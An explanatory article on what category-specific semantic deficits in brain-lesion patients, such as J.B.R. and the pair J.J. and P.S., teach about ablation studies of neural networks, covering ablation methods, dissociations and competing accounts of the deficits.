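# Lessons from category-specific semantic deficits in brain lesion patients for model ablation studies

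## How damage is used to infer function in brains and neural networks

Neuropsychologists study how the mind is organised by examining people with *lesions*, or damage to part of the brain. An injury that takes away one ability and spares another is evidence about how functions are divided in the healthy brain. Researchers apply the same reasoning to artificial neural networks, the software behind chatbots and image recognition. They deliberately disable part of a trained network, a method called *ablation*, and observe how its behaviour changes. Damage to part of a network is also called a lesion.

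People with a *category-specific semantic deficit* have lost far more knowledge about one category of things, such as animals, than about others. Researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about what can be inferred from this loss, and in the process they have found several ways that inferring function from damage can go wrong. Some of the same errors can occur in ablation studies of neural networks.

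*Category Specific Semantic Impairments* (Warrington and Shallice, 1984) describes J.B.R., a student who after a brain infection could identify 90% of pictured objects but only 6% of pictured animals and plants. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a comparable pattern in a network that processes images, sound and text. They suppressed the 10% of units in its visual part that responded most selectively to faces. The network then identified almost no faces but kept most of its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects.

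In both brains and neural networks, if damage to part P impairs ability A but spares ability B, researchers infer that P serves A. The spared ability matters as much as the impaired one, because a drowsy patient fails every test, and so does a network with too many parts removed. If B survives, the patient can evidently still see the pictures, follow the instructions and answer.

Damage can support conclusions about how abilities depend on each other or about what a particular region does, and these need different evidence. On abilities, Mahon and Caramazza (2009), in *Concepts and Categories*, state that if damage can impair process X while process Y survives, X is not causally involved in Y. J.B.R. could still recognise a torch, so he did not need whatever he had lost to do it. This conclusion does not depend on where the damage was, so it holds even though his scan showed widespread damage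 in both temporal lobes. On regions, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, hold that a region is causally implicated in a computation when damage there *consistently* produces a specific deficit, so a single patient is rarely enough.

People who ablate networks usually want to draw a conclusion about the part they disabled, since they know exactly which part it was. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes the common practice, in which researchers silence one small component, measure performance again, and take a drop as evidence that the component is causally responsible for some computation. But a drop doesn't by itself show that the component performs the computation, just as a lamp going out when its cable is cut doesn't show that the cable produces the light.

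### Testing what a patient knows

Semantic knowledge is knowledge of what things are and what words mean, such as that whales have no legs or that towels are used to dry people. It differs from memory for events in one's own life, which J.B.R. had also largely lost. Psychologists cannot observe semantic knowledge directly, so they test it with tasks, all of which also require other abilities.

Naming pictures is the simplest test, but a patient can know what a thing is and fail to find its name. Warrington and Shallice's second patient, a naval officer called S.B.Y., named none of the 48 objects they showed him, but he identified 75% of the objects when they also accepted descriptions. Someone who counted only names would have concluded that he knew nothing about objects.

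In a defining task, the patient hears a word and explains what it means. The task depends on hearing and fluent speech instead of vision, and someone has to judge whether each answer is adequate. Warrington and Shallice used three independent judges, who gave credit when there was reasonable evidence that the patient had conveyed the core concept, but not when the patient gave only the broad category. S.B.Y. got credit for defining a submarine as "ship that goes underneath sea", but "an animal" for a duck and "bird that flies" for a wasp got none. The rule about broad categories matters because, as Mahon and Caramazza note, patients with these deficits often know that a picture shows an animal without knowing which one.

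In word-picture matching, the patient hears a word and points to one of several pictures, so the test doesn't require speech. Two of the patients in the 1984 study spoke too poorly to define anything, so Warrington and Shallice gave them this test with five pictures at a time, all from the same category. Guessing would give 20% correct. One of the two, K.B., chose correctly on 45% of trials with animals, 55% with foods and 85% with objects.

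No single task isolates conceptual knowledge, but consistent failure across different tasks comes close. If a patient fails with animals whether they are shown or described, and whether the patient answers by speaking or pointing, then damaged vision or speech is a poor explanation. Mahon and Caramazza locate the deficit in conceptual knowledge for this reason. They cite a patient, E.W., who had trouble naming animals and answering spoken questions about them, but answered the same kinds of question about other things normally. E.W. also could not reliably tell pictures of real animals from pictures of invented ones. Researchers take that judgement to depend on an earlier, visual stage of recognition, so a deficit in knowledge can occur alongside other deficits.

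### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation whose smallest working parts are called *units*, or neurons, though they resemble brain cells only loosely. A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the unit's *activation*. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the network performs well. The weights then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

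Units are arranged in *layers*, and each layer takes its input from the results of earlier ones. Most language models are transformers, which split text into short pieces, roughly words, and keep a list of numbers for each piece. Every layer updates these lists in two steps. First, *attention heads* carry information from one position in the text to another. For example, in "the keys to the cabinet are", they carry the information that "keys" is plural to the place where the verb belongs. Then blocks of ordinary units, called MLP blocks, process each position separately.

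*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) explains that every head and block in this design reads from a shared running total, the *residual stream*, and adds its output to it. A component's output can therefore influence every component downstream, so ablating it changes their inputs.

Researchers choose how finely to divide the network. The models that Li and Subramani studied contain between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, or between 229,376 and 350,208 individual units. Units are not always the natural choice. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a single unit may respond to several unrelated things, and one interpretable property may correspond to a *direction in activation space*, which is a particular combination of activations across many units. Researchers can ablate a direction by removing that combination and leaving the rest of the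 activity alone. The word *component* covers whatever the researcher ablates, whether a unit, an attention head, a layer or a direction.

### How researchers disable a component

The word "ablation" has two uses in machine learning. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) traces the term in technical systems to Newell, who proposed removing components to see what each contributed. Engineers now often apply it to design comparisons, in which they train a network without some feature to check whether the feature is worth having. That network can learn to work without the feature during training. In the sense borrowed from neuroscience, the researcher damages a network that has already finished training, without retraining it afterward.

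The researcher gives the intact network a set of test questions and records its accuracy. The network then answers the same questions again while a few lines of code replace the chosen component's activation with another value before the later layers receive it. The researcher compares the two scores.

The value that should replace the original activation is less obvious. Suppose a unit's activation is 7 when the model reads a sentence about "the keys", 3 for the same sentence with "the key" instead, and 4 on average over a large body of text.

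- *Zero ablation* sets the activation to 0, whatever the sentence.
- *Mean ablation* sets it to 4. The unit no longer distinguishes one input from another, but the later layers still receive a typical amount from it.
- *Counterfactual ablation* sets it to 3 while the model reads the sentence about "the keys". The replacement comes from a contrasting input, so the unit keeps everything the two sentences share and loses only what separates singular from plural.

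If a model writes "is" where it should write "are" after researchers ablate a unit, the unit was carrying information about grammatical number. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) gives the usual reason for replacing a component's activation with its mean rather than zero, which is that the component may never take the value zero in normal operation. The choice can change a study's results considerably. Researchers can also vary the amount of damage. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), Roll, Kries and colleagues zeroed a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of the weights in one part of a layer, which is closer than all-or-nothing damage to the graded severity that doctors see.

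Removing almost any part of a model may reduce its accuracy, so the effect of a targeted ablation needs to be compared with that of a random one. Li and Subramani use a *random-ablation control*, in which they ablate the same number and types of components, drawn at random from outside the set under study. They then subtract the accuracy after targeted ablation from the accuracy after random ablation, and divide by the accuracy of the intact model. Suppose a model scores 90% intact, 80% after random ablation and 35% after targeted ablation. The result is (80 − 35) / 90, or 0.5. Comparing the targeted ablation with the intact model alone would have given 0.61, because that figure includes the harm that random ablation also causes.

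### Single and double dissociations

Suppose another network names 90% of animals and 90% of tools correctly when intact. A researcher ablates component P, restores it, and then ablates component Q.

| | Animals named | Tools named |
|---|---|---|
| P ablated | 30% | 85% |
| Q ablated | 85% | 30% |

The row for P alone shows a *single dissociation*: damage impairs one task much more than another. This could mean that P serves animal naming, or that animals are simply harder to name, so any damage would impair animal naming first. Adding the row for Q gives a *double dissociation*, in which one case of damage impairs task A more than task B and another impairs B more than A. If animals were simply harder to name, damage to Q should not have severely impaired tool naming while barely affecting animal naming. Neuropsychologists have disputed how much a double dissociation establishes beyond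 this.

Double dissociations are seldom clean in practice. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) identified the 0.1% of units that mattered most for each of 46 tasks in six language models, then applied counterfactual ablation to them. Ablating the units for one language task cut accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% and on reasoning tasks by less than 0.5%. Ablating the units for a task about the physical world cut accuracy on similar tasks by 16.0% and on other kinds of task by 4.1%. Both ablations were selective, as a double dissociation requires, but the language ablations were more so. The models' writing showed a matching pattern, in which damage to the language units caused grammatical errors in mostly sound reasoning, while damage to the physical-reasoning units produced well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

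### Where patients and models differ

Researchers can't choose where a patient's lesion falls. Fridriksson and colleagues call strokes natural experiments, but they are poorly designed ones, because a stroke destroys the tissue that a blocked or burst artery supplied, whatever that tissue's function. All four patients in the 1984 study had the same infection, with damage mainly in both temporal lobes. A researcher who wants to know what half of that damage would have done has to wait for another patient, whose brain and education will be different.

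Patients also tend to have no baseline test results from before their brain damage. No psychologist had tested J.B.R.'s knowledge of daffodils before he fell ill, and Warrington and Shallice had to assume that S.B.Y. would once have scored at least in the high average range on intelligence tests. Researchers usually compare the patient with a healthy person of similar age and occupation, which is reasonable but doesn't establish what the patient used to know.

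Neither difficulty arises with a network. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same 175-picture naming test that 278 people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, had taken. The intact model named 158 pictures correctly. The researchers dropped the other 17 so that any later error would come from the damage. They then damaged the model in 4,000 ways, varying the layer, the share of units and the strength of the disturbance, and repeated each with 50 random draws. This made 200,000 experiments, all starting from the same intact model.

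A patient's brain keeps changing after the injury. The patients whose scores Yang and colleagues used were on average almost four years past their strokes, so their errors reflected recovery and practice as well as the original damage. A network with fixed weights learns nothing between the ablation and the test, but its later layers may still partly make up for the missing component during the same run, which researchers call *self-repair*.

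Researchers can also observe more of a network than of a brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) points out that they can read every weight and activation in a network without noise, while brain recordings are noisy and nearly always partial. When an explanation of brain data falls short, a neuroscientist can appeal to input from an unrecorded region. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) observes that someone studying a network can't do this, and that even complete knowledge of the low-level details may not yield a satisfying explanation. Better access makes an ablation easier to carry out and check, but researchers still have to interpret the result.

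The evidence is mixed on whether damaged networks fail in the same ways as damaged brains. For 79.5% of their patients, Yang and colleagues found some form of damage to a model that reproduced the patient's whole profile of naming errors. Roll and colleagues, who used other models and a broader language test, saw the full range of symptoms they looked for, but in proportions largely unlike those in people. These results are compatible, because a search through thousands of kinds of damage may find a match that typical damage would not produce. Inferring function from damage requires that damaging a part impairs one ability and spares another. The model's errors don't have to resemble human ones, and the inference can fail in the same ways whether or not they do. Roll and colleagues are careful to treat the effects of a lesion as a stress test of the model, not as a picture of what the component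 normally does.

### The steps of an ablation study

An ablation study involves a series of decisions, and a mistake at one step carries through to the rest.

1. Choose test items. If the animals on the test are less familiar than the tools, a difference in scores may have nothing to do with category.
2. Choose how to disable the component: zero, mean or counterfactual ablation.
3. Decide whether the difference in scores is a real dissociation, given chance, unequal difficulty and the harm that random damage does.
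4. Separate what the component contributed from the way the rest of the network responded to its absence.
5. If a second ablation gives the reverse pattern, decide what the double dissociation shows.
6. Name the component's function. "Ablating it impairs the naming of animals" is a measurement, while "it stores knowledge of animals" is a theory.

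## Patients who lost knowledge of living or nonliving things

Before the 1980s, doctors had noticed that some brain-damaged patients knew much more about objects than about animals, or the reverse. The neurologist J. M. Nielsen described one patient of each kind in 1946. When Warrington and Shallice set out to measure the difference in J.B.R. and three other patients, they noted that such reports were few and mostly anecdotal.

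### Four patients recovering from encephalitis

All four patients had survived herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain that often damages the temporal lobes, at the sides of the head. J.B.R., 23, studied electronics. S.B.Y., the naval officer, was 48. K.B., 60, and I.N.G., 44, were housewives. Three of the four had tried to eat things that weren't food while they were most ill, and all four had severe amnesia. J.B.R. and S.B.Y. still spoke fluently and scored about average on intelligence tests. Both could match photographs of the same object taken from usual and unusual angles without error, so they evidently saw shapes well enough.

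The main test used 96 coloured pictures, 48 of animals and plants and 48 of objects, whose names were about equally common in English. J.B.R. and S.B.Y. first named or described each picture, then heard the names and defined them. The table gives the percentage of answers that the judges accepted.

| | Living things, pictures | Living things, spoken names | Objects, pictures | Objects, spoken names |
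|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.B.R. | 6% | 8% | 90% | 79% |
| S.B.Y. | 0% | 0% | 75% | 52% |

J.B.R. defined a compass as "tools for telling direction you are going" and a briefcase as a "small case used by students to carry papers". He could say only "don't know" for a parrot and "unusual" for an ostrich. S.B.Y. explained that an umbrella protects you from water, but he thought holly was something to drink. J.B.R. still gave the right broad category for 90% of the living things he heard named. He called a daffodil a "plant" and a snail "an insect animal".

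The result held with a different list of 80 names, which J.B.R. attempted twice in one day. He defined 15% of the living things and 85% of the objects on the first attempt, and 10% and 75% on the second.

Warrington and Shallice also compared foods with objects, because J.B.R. seemed to have trouble with food names. He identified 20% of pictured foods and 87% of pictured objects. They then put real foods and objects in front of him and asked him to mime what one does with them. He managed 20% of the foods and 65% of the objects, so his trouble with foods wasn't just difficulty putting descriptions into words. Foods weren't unfamiliar either, since healthy people rated them the most familiar of the kinds of item in these tests for a given word frequency.

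### What "category-specific" means

Researchers call an impairment "category-specific" even when the patient has also lost some knowledge of other categories. Mahon and Caramazza describe these impairments as "disproportionate or even selective", and they are usually disproportionate. S.B.Y. and J.B.R. had lost a good deal of knowledge about objects, even though objects were their better-preserved category. S.B.Y. could define only about half of the object names in the main test. On a set of 40 simple line drawings, mostly of objects, he identified 50% and J.B.R. identified 68%. Warrington and Shallice would have expected any healthy adult to identify nearly all of them.

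Patients also usually kept some knowledge of the damaged category. In 1983, three years after his illness, J.B.R. took the word-picture matching test and was right on 67% of trials with animals, 60% with foods and 98% with objects. His score with animals was far above the 20% expected from guessing, even though he had identified almost none of the living things in the earlier picture test. I.N.G. scored 80% with animals, 85% with foods and 97% with objects. Her deficit was statistically reliable but far milder than J.B.R.'s well-known results would suggest.

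S.B.Y. also had more trouble with concrete words than with abstract ones. Among less common words, he could define 94% of the abstract ones but only 50% of the concrete ones. He explained malice as "to show bad will against somebody" but described ink as a food. A deficit for living things can therefore be part of a wider pattern that a test confined to animals and tools would not reveal.

### The categories that broke the pattern

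Warrington and Shallice asked J.B.R. to define 12 words from each of 26 categories to find which categories his loss affected. A healthy person of the same age and occupation defined the same words. The researchers also calculated an expected score for J.B.R. in each category from his success with other words of similar frequency. These are some of the scores, out of 12.

| Category | J.B.R. | Expected for J.B.R. | Healthy person |
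|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 10 | 8.5 | 11 |
| Vehicles | 10 | 9.4 | 9 |
| Body parts | 10 | 10.3 | 11 |
| Animals | 6 | 9.5 | 11 |
| Insects | 3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Musical instruments | 2 | 8.1 | 12 |
| Fabrics | 2 | 8.5 | 8 |
| Gemstones | 1 | 6.1 | 8 |
| Fruit | 0 | 7.7 | 9 |
| Vegetables | 0 | 6.9 | 11 |

His scores fell into two clusters. He averaged more than 80% on his ten best categories and less than 10% on his ten worst, with little in between, as one would expect if the damage had spared some kinds of knowledge and ruined others. But the clusters do not divide neatly into living and nonliving things. He could define hardly any musical instruments, fabrics or gemstones, though all are nonliving. The food pictures, of which he had identified only a fifth, included nonliving things such as bread and ice cream as well as mushrooms. He defined body parts, which belong to living things,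 about as well as the healthy person did.

J.B.R. is the best-known example of a patient who lost knowledge of animals, but his score of 6 out of 12 on animals was not significantly below what was expected for him. The words on this test were among the more typical members of each category, whereas the 96 pictures had included less typical animals such as a flamingo and a lobster, so he may have kept some knowledge of the most common animals.

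Warrington and Shallice suggested that people tell fabrics and gemstones apart mainly by their sensory qualities, as they do animals, and this idea became central to one theory of these deficits. They admitted that musical instruments and body parts were anomalies, and left open whether word frequency or some finer division of knowledge was responsible. If they had tested only furniture and fruit, they would have found no anomalies, and "living against nonliving" would have seemed to describe the deficits exactly. An ablation study that compares only two categories has the same weakness, because many different distinctions could separate them.

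### Patients with the reverse pattern

*Category Specific Access Dysphasia* (Warrington and McCarthy, 1983) had already described a patient, V.E.R., with the opposite deficit, which counts against the idea that living things are simply harder. After a large left-hemisphere stroke, she appeared unable to produce meaningful sentences or understand the simplest spoken instructions. But when she only had to match words to items in front of her, she still understood the names of foods, animals and flowers much better than the names of objects.

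*Categories of knowledge* (Warrington and McCarthy, 1987) describes a second such patient, Y.O.T. She too had a severe loss of language and understood the names of foods and living things better than those of objects. She had more difficulty with small objects that people handle than with large man-made ones. She also understood names that pick out one famous person, such as Churchill, better than common surnames such as Jones. As with J.B.R., testing a wider range of items revealed divisions that comparing only living and nonliving things would have missed.

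V.E.R. and Y.O.T. may have differed from J.B.R. and S.B.Y. in the kind of damage they had as well as in the category it affected. When J.B.R. saw the same drawings twice in one day, he tended to recognise and miss the same ones, which Warrington and Shallice took as a sign that the missing knowledge was gone. They could check this only for sets made up mostly of objects, because he knew too few living things for his successes to vary much. V.E.R. and Y.O.T. were less consistent, and the speed of testing affected how well they did. Warrington and McCarthy concluded that both women mainly had trouble reaching knowledge that was still there. For V.E.R., they proposed that the system for a category became temporarily unresponsive after use.

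### Two opposite patients tested on the same items

Another weakness of comparisons between studies is that the patients took different tests. Hillis and Caramazza (1991), in *Category-Specific Naming and Comprehension Impairment*, avoided this by giving two patients the same 144 items from ten categories, with names of similar average length. J.J., a 67-year-old retired executive, had had a stroke. P.S., who was 45 and ran a small contracting business, had suffered a severe blow to the head. The table shows how many pictures each could name aloud six months after his injury.

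| | Animals | Vegetables | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.J. | 91% | Counted with everything else | 20% |
| P.S. | 39% | 25% | 90% |

When asked to define a heron, J.J. began, "This bird has a long neck and legs", and added that it lives near water. P.S. thought it was a fish. P.S. did better with an apricot, describing it as "like a peach, only smaller", while J.J. could remember only that it was some kind of fruit.

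The contrast was stable over two weeks of earlier testing, in which Hillis and Caramazza asked the patients to name all 144 pictures seven times. J.J. never named fewer than 72% of the animals or more than 17% of the other things. P.S. improved with animals towards the end, from 39% in the first session to 72% in the last, but he remained much better with the categories he had kept. Seven months after the scores in the table, J.J. could name every animal and had recovered much of his ability to name other things, though he still named only 58% to 70% of the items in most other categories.

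Their interests before the injuries could not easily account for the difference. J.J., who kept his knowledge of animals, had no particular interest in them and spent his free time on carpentry and mechanics. P.S. lost his knowledge of animals even though he had hunted, visited wildlife reserves and watched documentaries about them.

The size of the deficit depended heavily on the task. When P.S. only had to judge whether a spoken word matched a picture, he was right for 93.5% of animals and 100% of the things outside his two weak categories. Hillis and Caramazza point out that a person can make this judgement without knowing everything about an item. Someone who knows that dolphins live in the sea can tell that a dolphin and a horse don't match. By 13 months after his injury, P.S. also defined most animals and vegetables acceptably, though about 16% of these definitions were clearly wrong.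 All his definitions of other things were accurate.

J.J. and P.S. showed a double dissociation between animals and most other categories. J.J. retained his knowledge of animals but did badly with vegetables, furniture and clothing, while P.S. did badly with both animals and vegetables. This contrast is narrower than people sometimes suggest when they cite the pair as evidence that knowledge of living and nonliving things can each survive without the other.

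### How common each pattern is

Capitani, Laiacona and colleagues (2003), in *What Are the Facts of Semantic Category-Specific Deficits?*, reviewed the published cases and found 79 with enough information to use. Of these, 61 patients did worse with biological categories and 18 with artefacts, or man-made things. Mahon and Caramazza put the number of reported cases above one hundred by 2009.

The ratio of 61 to 18 is not a measure of how often each deficit follows brain damage, because researchers write up patients who strike them as unusual. Warrington and Shallice chose their four because the difference was already visible in the clinic. Capitani and colleagues also judged that fewer than half of the cases had data that could be interpreted both statistically and theoretically. The reverse pattern exists, but both patterns have fewer well-documented cases than those totals.

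These deficits can affect some living things and spare others. Capitani and colleagues concluded that animals form one category in these deficits and fruit and vegetables another. *Category-specific naming deficit following cerebral infarction* (Hart, Berndt and Caramazza, 1985) described a stroke patient, M.D., who performed normally on a large set of language tests but had striking difficulty naming fruits and vegetables. *Questioning the Living/Nonliving Dichotomy* (Siri, Kensinger and colleagues, 2003) contrasts him with E.W., who had severe trouble with animals but was normal with fruits, vegetables and objects. M.D.'s case is weaker evidence of lost knowledge than E.W.'s, because his reported difficulty was with naming, while she also failed to answer questions about animals.

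Siri and colleagues' patient, J.P., fits none of these groupings well. He was a 22-year-old student when he contracted herpes simplex encephalitis, and surgeons had to remove part of his left temporal lobe. His family noticed that he struggled to name things "that you can buy at the supermarket". Tests over six years confirmed a lasting problem with fruits, vegetables and musical instruments. J.P. had also lost much of his sense of taste, and he blamed his trouble with food names on a lack of interest in food, but that could hardly explain his trouble with musical instruments.

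On a first naming test, J.P. did as well as healthy students with animals, tools, vehicles, clothing and furniture. On a harder test with more pictures, he scored below the healthy range in all five. Healthy students had made almost no errors on the first test, which was too easy to reveal his milder loss in the categories that seemed intact.

### Where the damage was

Several of these patients had temporal lobe damage, but their lesions varied widely. The encephalitis patients had damage on both sides of the brain, and V.E.R.'s stroke destroyed a large area of the left hemisphere. J.J.'s stroke damaged his left temporal lobe and parts of the basal ganglia, which lie deep in the brain. P.S. had a large lesion in the left temporal lobe and smaller ones in the right temporal and frontal lobes.

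J.J. and P.S. therefore had opposite deficits after damage mainly to the same lobe. P.S.'s lesion there was further forward and did not reach as high, so the exact position may have mattered. Hillis and Caramazza could not determine which part of either lesion was responsible, because they had only one patient of each kind and the patients' other damage differed. They argued from these two cases that the brain organises word meanings by category, but left open how it does so.

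## Competing explanations of the patients' deficits

The simplest explanation of these deficits is that the brain stores knowledge of living and nonliving things in separate places, so an injury can destroy either one. This explanation does not fit some patients well. J.B.R. lost his knowledge of musical instruments and gemstones as well as of many living things, and E.W. had severe trouble with animals but none with fruit and vegetables. Researchers have developed three main alternatives.

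The *sensory/functional account* holds that the brain stores knowledge by type of feature. People tell a leopard from similar animals mainly by how it looks, and a desk from other furniture mainly by what it is for. Damage to stored sensory knowledge should therefore impair knowledge of leopards more than knowledge of desks. The *domain-specific account* holds that evolution produced separate neural systems for a few categories, such as animals and plant life. The *correlated-feature account* holds that categories differ in how their features occur together, so the same damage can affect one category more than another even if no category has its own store.

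All three explanations allow for patients like J.B.R. and patients like V.E.R., who had the reverse deficit. The explanations make different predictions about which categories fail together and which kinds of knowledge a patient loses.

| Account | Categories that fail together | Knowledge that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory/functional | Those that people know mainly by sensory qualities, including fabrics and gemstones, or those that people know mainly by use | Sensory more than functional if living things fail, and the reverse if nonliving things fail |
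| Domain-specific | Members of one evolved domain, such as animals without plants | All kinds of knowledge about that domain |
| Correlated-feature | Those with a similar mix of shared and distinctive features, depending on how severe the damage is | Features that get little support from others, whether sensory or functional |

### Storing knowledge by type of feature

Warrington and Shallice suggested the sensory/functional account partly because of J.B.R.'s trouble with fabrics and gemstones. Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, add that Y.O.T. kept good knowledge of very large outdoor objects such as bridges and windmills, which people may know mostly by sight. The account also fits what neuroscientists already knew, that different brain areas handle information from different senses.

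A loss of visual knowledge alone could not explain the patients' deficits. If J.B.R. had lost only visual knowledge of parrots, he should still have known that they can talk and that people keep them as pets, but he said only "don't know". In 1988, Silveri and Gainotti described another patient, who was asked to identify animals from spoken descriptions that left out their appearance, such as "king of the jungle". Healthy people rated these descriptions easy, but the patient identified only 58% of the animals.

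Farah and McClelland built a small neural network to test whether damage to visual knowledge alone could cause both losses. To estimate how much each kind of feature matters, they first gave 42 students dictionary definitions of living and nonliving things from the 1984 study. Half underlined every description of an item's appearance, and the other half underlined every description of what it does or is for.

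| | Visual descriptions per item | Functional descriptions per item | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living things | 2.68 | 0.35 | 7.7 to 1 |
| Nonliving things | 1.57 | 1.11 | 1.4 to 1 |

The counts supported the original idea for living things, whose definitions were overwhelmingly visual, but not for nonliving things, whose definitions also contained more visual than functional description. The ratio of visual to functional description for living things may also be too high, because some facts fit neither category. A camel's habitat, for example, is neither part of its appearance nor something it does, so neither group had a clear reason to underline it. When testing patients, however, researchers have counted questions about where an animal lives as tests of functional knowledge.

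The network had 24 units for names, 24 for pictures and 80 for meanings. Of the 80, 60 stood for visual features and 20 for functional ones, close to the overall ratio in the definitions. Connections ran in both directions within and between these groups, but none linked names directly to pictures, so the network could get from a picture to a name only through the meaning units.

The researchers then made up ten living and ten nonliving things, each a random pattern of activation not based on any real animal or tool. Living things used an average of 16.1 visual units and 2.1 functional units, and nonliving things used 9.4 and 6.7. The two categories differed only in these averages. During training, the network received an item's name or picture, activation circulated for ten cycles, and a learning rule adjusted the weights to bring the result closer to the correct pattern. After 100 passes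 through the items, the network made no errors.

Farah and McClelland next destroyed a share of either the visual units or the functional units, starting from the intact network each time. They counted a response as correct if it was closer to the right item than to any of the other 19. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Units destroyed | Visual damage: living | Visual damage: nonliving | Functional damage: living | Functional damage: nonliving |
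|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 86% | 91% | 100% | 93% |
| 60% | 70% | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| 80% | 22% | 80% | 100% | 87% |
| 99% | 5% | 73% | 100% | 73% |

Damage to the visual units impaired the network's performance on living things more than on nonliving things, while damage to the functional units impaired its performance only on nonliving things. The network therefore showed a double dissociation between the two categories, although it had no separate part for either. The same pattern appeared in four variants of the network, including one with 40 visual and 40 functional units.

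The network matches patients less closely on the reverse deficit. With almost all its functional units gone, it still got 73% of nonliving things right, whereas J.J. could name only 20% of the things that weren't animals. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which counted the network's answer as correct if it was closer to the right item than to the other 19.

Visual damage also impaired the network's functional knowledge of living things. Each unit depends partly on activation from the other units in the same pattern. A living thing's two functional units normally get most of this support from its 16 or so visual units, and they don't reach their proper activation when those visual units are lost. A nonliving thing has about seven functional units, which can still support one another. With 99% of the visual units gone, the functional part of the pattern scored 0.65 for living things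 and 0.81 for nonliving things, compared with 1 for the intact network. Farah and McClelland describe this as the loss of a "critical mass" that a pattern needs to become active.

The sensory/functional account is therefore consistent with a patient who no longer knows that parrots talk. But the network lost more visual than functional knowledge of living things, so the account still predicts that such patients will know more about what animals do than about what they look like.

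McCarthy and Warrington (1988) described a patient who could identify 94% of living things from pictures but only 33% from their spoken names, while he identified 89% of nonliving things from their names. They suggested that the brain might have a separate store for each category and each type of input. In another simulation, Farah and McClelland produced a similar pattern by cutting connections between the name units and the visual units. With 80% of these connections cut, the network correctly identified 30% of living and 66% of nonliving things from their names, and it made no errors with pictures. Cutting all of them raised its score for the names of nonliving things from 66% to 80%, because the few remaining connections had been passing on misleading activation.

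### Evolved systems for animals and plants

Caramazza and Shelton (1998), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge Systems in the Brain*, argued that some patients have lost a category itself because the brain has distinct mechanisms for animate and inanimate things. They rejected the idea that category deficits are by-products of losing a type of feature.

Their new evidence came from E.W., whose deficit for animals followed a stroke. The sensory/functional account predicts that she should have lost more knowledge of how animals look than other knowledge about them, but she had not. Her preserved knowledge of fruit and vegetables also counts against that account, since people tell an apricot from a peach largely by appearance too.

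The evolutionary explanation is that natural selection could have produced neural mechanisms dedicated to recognising animals and others dedicated to plants. Animals could be predators or prey, and plants could be food, medicine or poison, so ancestors who recognised them quickly and reliably were more likely to survive. Most man-made things are too recent for selection to have produced dedicated mechanisms for them, so the brain would have to recognise them with more general ones.

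Separate mechanisms for animals and plants would explain why E.W. lost knowledge of animals but not of fruit, while M.D. had difficulty naming fruit and vegetables. They would also explain why a patient can lose all kinds of knowledge about a category. Musical instruments are harder to explain. J.B.R. could define hardly any, and J.P. had a lasting problem with them alongside fruit and vegetables, but a single evolved system for instruments and plant foods is implausible. The damage may have reached more than one system, especially after encephalitis, but that explanation could fit almost any combination of losses.

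The evidence from patients also does not establish the evolutionary part of the argument. E.W.'s case is evidence that an adult can lose knowledge of animals separately, but a brain might become organised that way through years of learning about animals and tools, without an inherited mechanism for either. Evidence about people who lacked the relevant experience would help to distinguish these possibilities, and defenders of the account later turned to it.

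### Damage spread through a single system

Some patients with Alzheimer's disease also have category deficits, although the disease causes widespread, patchy damage. Such damage seems unlikely to single out a store of visual features or a system for animals. Devlin, Gonnerman and colleagues (1998) addressed this in *Category-specific semantic deficits in focal and widespread brain damage* with a network that had a separate region for each type of feature but none for any category. Both localised and widespread damage produced category deficits, mainly because the categories differed in how their features correlated.

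Features are correlated when they tend to occur in the same things. Most things with fur also have legs and eyes, so a network that has learned about animals can use any of these features to help restore the others. In the model by Devlin and colleagues, these correlations protect knowledge of living things when damage is mild. Man-made things have fewer correlated features and depend more on individual distinctive ones, so the network begins to lose them one at a time. As damage grows, the remaining features of living things can no longer restore the missing ones, and knowledge of many living things collapses at about the same time. The model therefore predicts a small deficit for man-made things early in the disease and a larger one for living things later.

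Lorraine Tyler, Helen Moss and their colleagues start from similar ideas but predict the opposite order. They emphasise that recognising a particular thing requires its *distinctive* features. Fur and legs identify a tiger as an animal, while its stripes distinguish it from a lion. Few other features occur with stripes, so damage easily removes knowledge of them. The distinctive features of a tool tend to occur together. A saw's teeth, for example, occur with its use for cutting wood, and each can help to restore the other. Mild damage should therefore impair knowledge of animals first.

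Greer, van Casteren and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Semantic Categories from Distributed Featural Representations*, tested this reasoning in a network that learned 96 made-up concepts, split equally among land animals, birds, tools and furniture. The network had 368 input units, one for each feature, and had to reproduce the same features on an output layer after passing them through 50 hidden units. Each animal had 20 features, of which 15 were common to many animals and three were unique to it. Each tool or piece of furniture had 14, including two groups of three distinctive features that always occurred together.

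The researchers trained ten such networks and cut randomly chosen connections in steps of 10%, repeating the process five times for each network. The networks misidentified more animals than objects until 80% of the connections were gone. At 90%, they misidentified slightly more objects than animals. No distinctive features survived by that stage, so correct identifications were in effect due to chance, and the many features animals share narrowed the possible answers. When the networks misidentified an animal, they usually confused it with another member of the same category, whereas their errors with objects were more scattered.

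These results depend on how strongly Greer and colleagues built the difference they wanted to study into the network's concepts. They based the concepts on features that people listed for 93 real things. In those lists, pairs of distinctive features made up 20.0% of the correlated pairs for man-made things and 11.7% for living things, compared with 35.7% and 2.6% in the network's concepts. They acknowledge that they exaggerated the difference. With more realistic concepts, the early deficit for animals might have been smaller.

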